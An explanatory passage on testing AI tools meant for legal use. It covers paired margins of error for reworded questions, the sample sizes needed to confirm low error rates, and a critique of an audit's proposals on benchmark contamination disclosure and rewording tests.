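Paired statistics use the fact that the same questions appear in both conditions. In a constructed test of 200 questions with one rewording each, the results might be:

| | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: right** | 156 | 24 |
| **Original: wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. Only the 34 questions with changed results contribute to the fall. If *b* answers turned wrong, *g* turned right and there are *n* questions, the fall is (*b* − *g*) / *n*, and its 95% margin of error is approximately

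1.96 × √(*b* + *g* − (*b* − *g*)² / *n*) / *n* ≈ 0.056.

The fall is 7 points, give or take 5.6. The margin would be 6.7 points if the two sets of answers were treated as unrelated instead of paired by question. Pairing narrows the margin more when few answers change. If 15 answers had changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the fall would still be 7 points, but the margin would be 3.8.

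If testers reword each question five times, they should calculate the share of rewordings the model answered correctly for each question, then compare that share with the original result. The rewordings of a question are not independent of each other, so counting them as five separate questions would make the result look too certain.

#### How many questions are enough

The checking threshold also determines how large the test needs to be. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 12.5%, a firm needs 23 correct answers out of 23 randomly chosen questions. For 2.5%, it needs 119 out of 119, and after a single error it would have to test more. For the 0.2% threshold for invented citations, it would need about 1,500 correct answers in a row, so looking up the citations takes less work.

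Finally, some of the intended users should try the tool on test cases, and experts should score the work they hand in. A tool may answer every version of a test question correctly and still fail in use because a busy lawyer trusts a bad answer or overlooks a warning.

### The audit's proposals for disclosure and testing

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that developers should publish a contamination analysis with their benchmark scores, so that employers, judges and regulators know how far to trust the scores. For high-stakes systems, they want regulators to require benchmarks that are not in the training data, tests for memorized questions, rewording tests that include indirect references, and standardized disclosure of methods.

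Requiring unseen questions is the strongest of these proposals. An independent body should keep the questions private, because published paraphrases would soon become training material.

The tests for memorized questions are less useful to someone choosing a tool. If a model has memorized part of MMLU, its MMLU score becomes less credible, but the buyer still doesn't know how often the model will be wrong about a new client. A private test measures that error rate, whether or not the model has memorized old exams. Disclosure of contamination is still useful when a developer advertises a product with exam scores.

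Any evaluation of a tool that the public will use should include rewording tests. Ordinary paraphrases and client-style questions should come before indirect references, which few people would write. In the audit, a regulator would have seen most of the overall effect from plain paraphrase alone. It lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, compared with 7.0 under indirect reference. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost about 13.5 points under plain paraphrase and 14.6 under indirect reference.

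Reddy M and Karmakar offer their three experiments as a low-cost template for such audits, but the cost is low partly because the template leaves out expert review and uses too few questions to approve or reject a product. In their table, GPT-4o gains 8.9 points on paraphrases it wrote itself, a gain that depends on one of the two original scores that don't fit the audit's other figures. If an official audit had this problem, an error in a table could favor one company's model. Standardized disclosure should therefore give at least an independent reviewer every question, rewording and raw reply.

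The proposals also leave out questions where the answer should change and questions with missing facts, so a developer could pass the rewording test with a model that ignores new evidence. The accuracy declaration that the EU requires would be a practical place to report all of these results. A provider could state accuracy on the original questions, on checked rewordings and on versions with a changed fact, along with the margins of error and the number of wordings. A court or hospital could then compare these figures with the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile.
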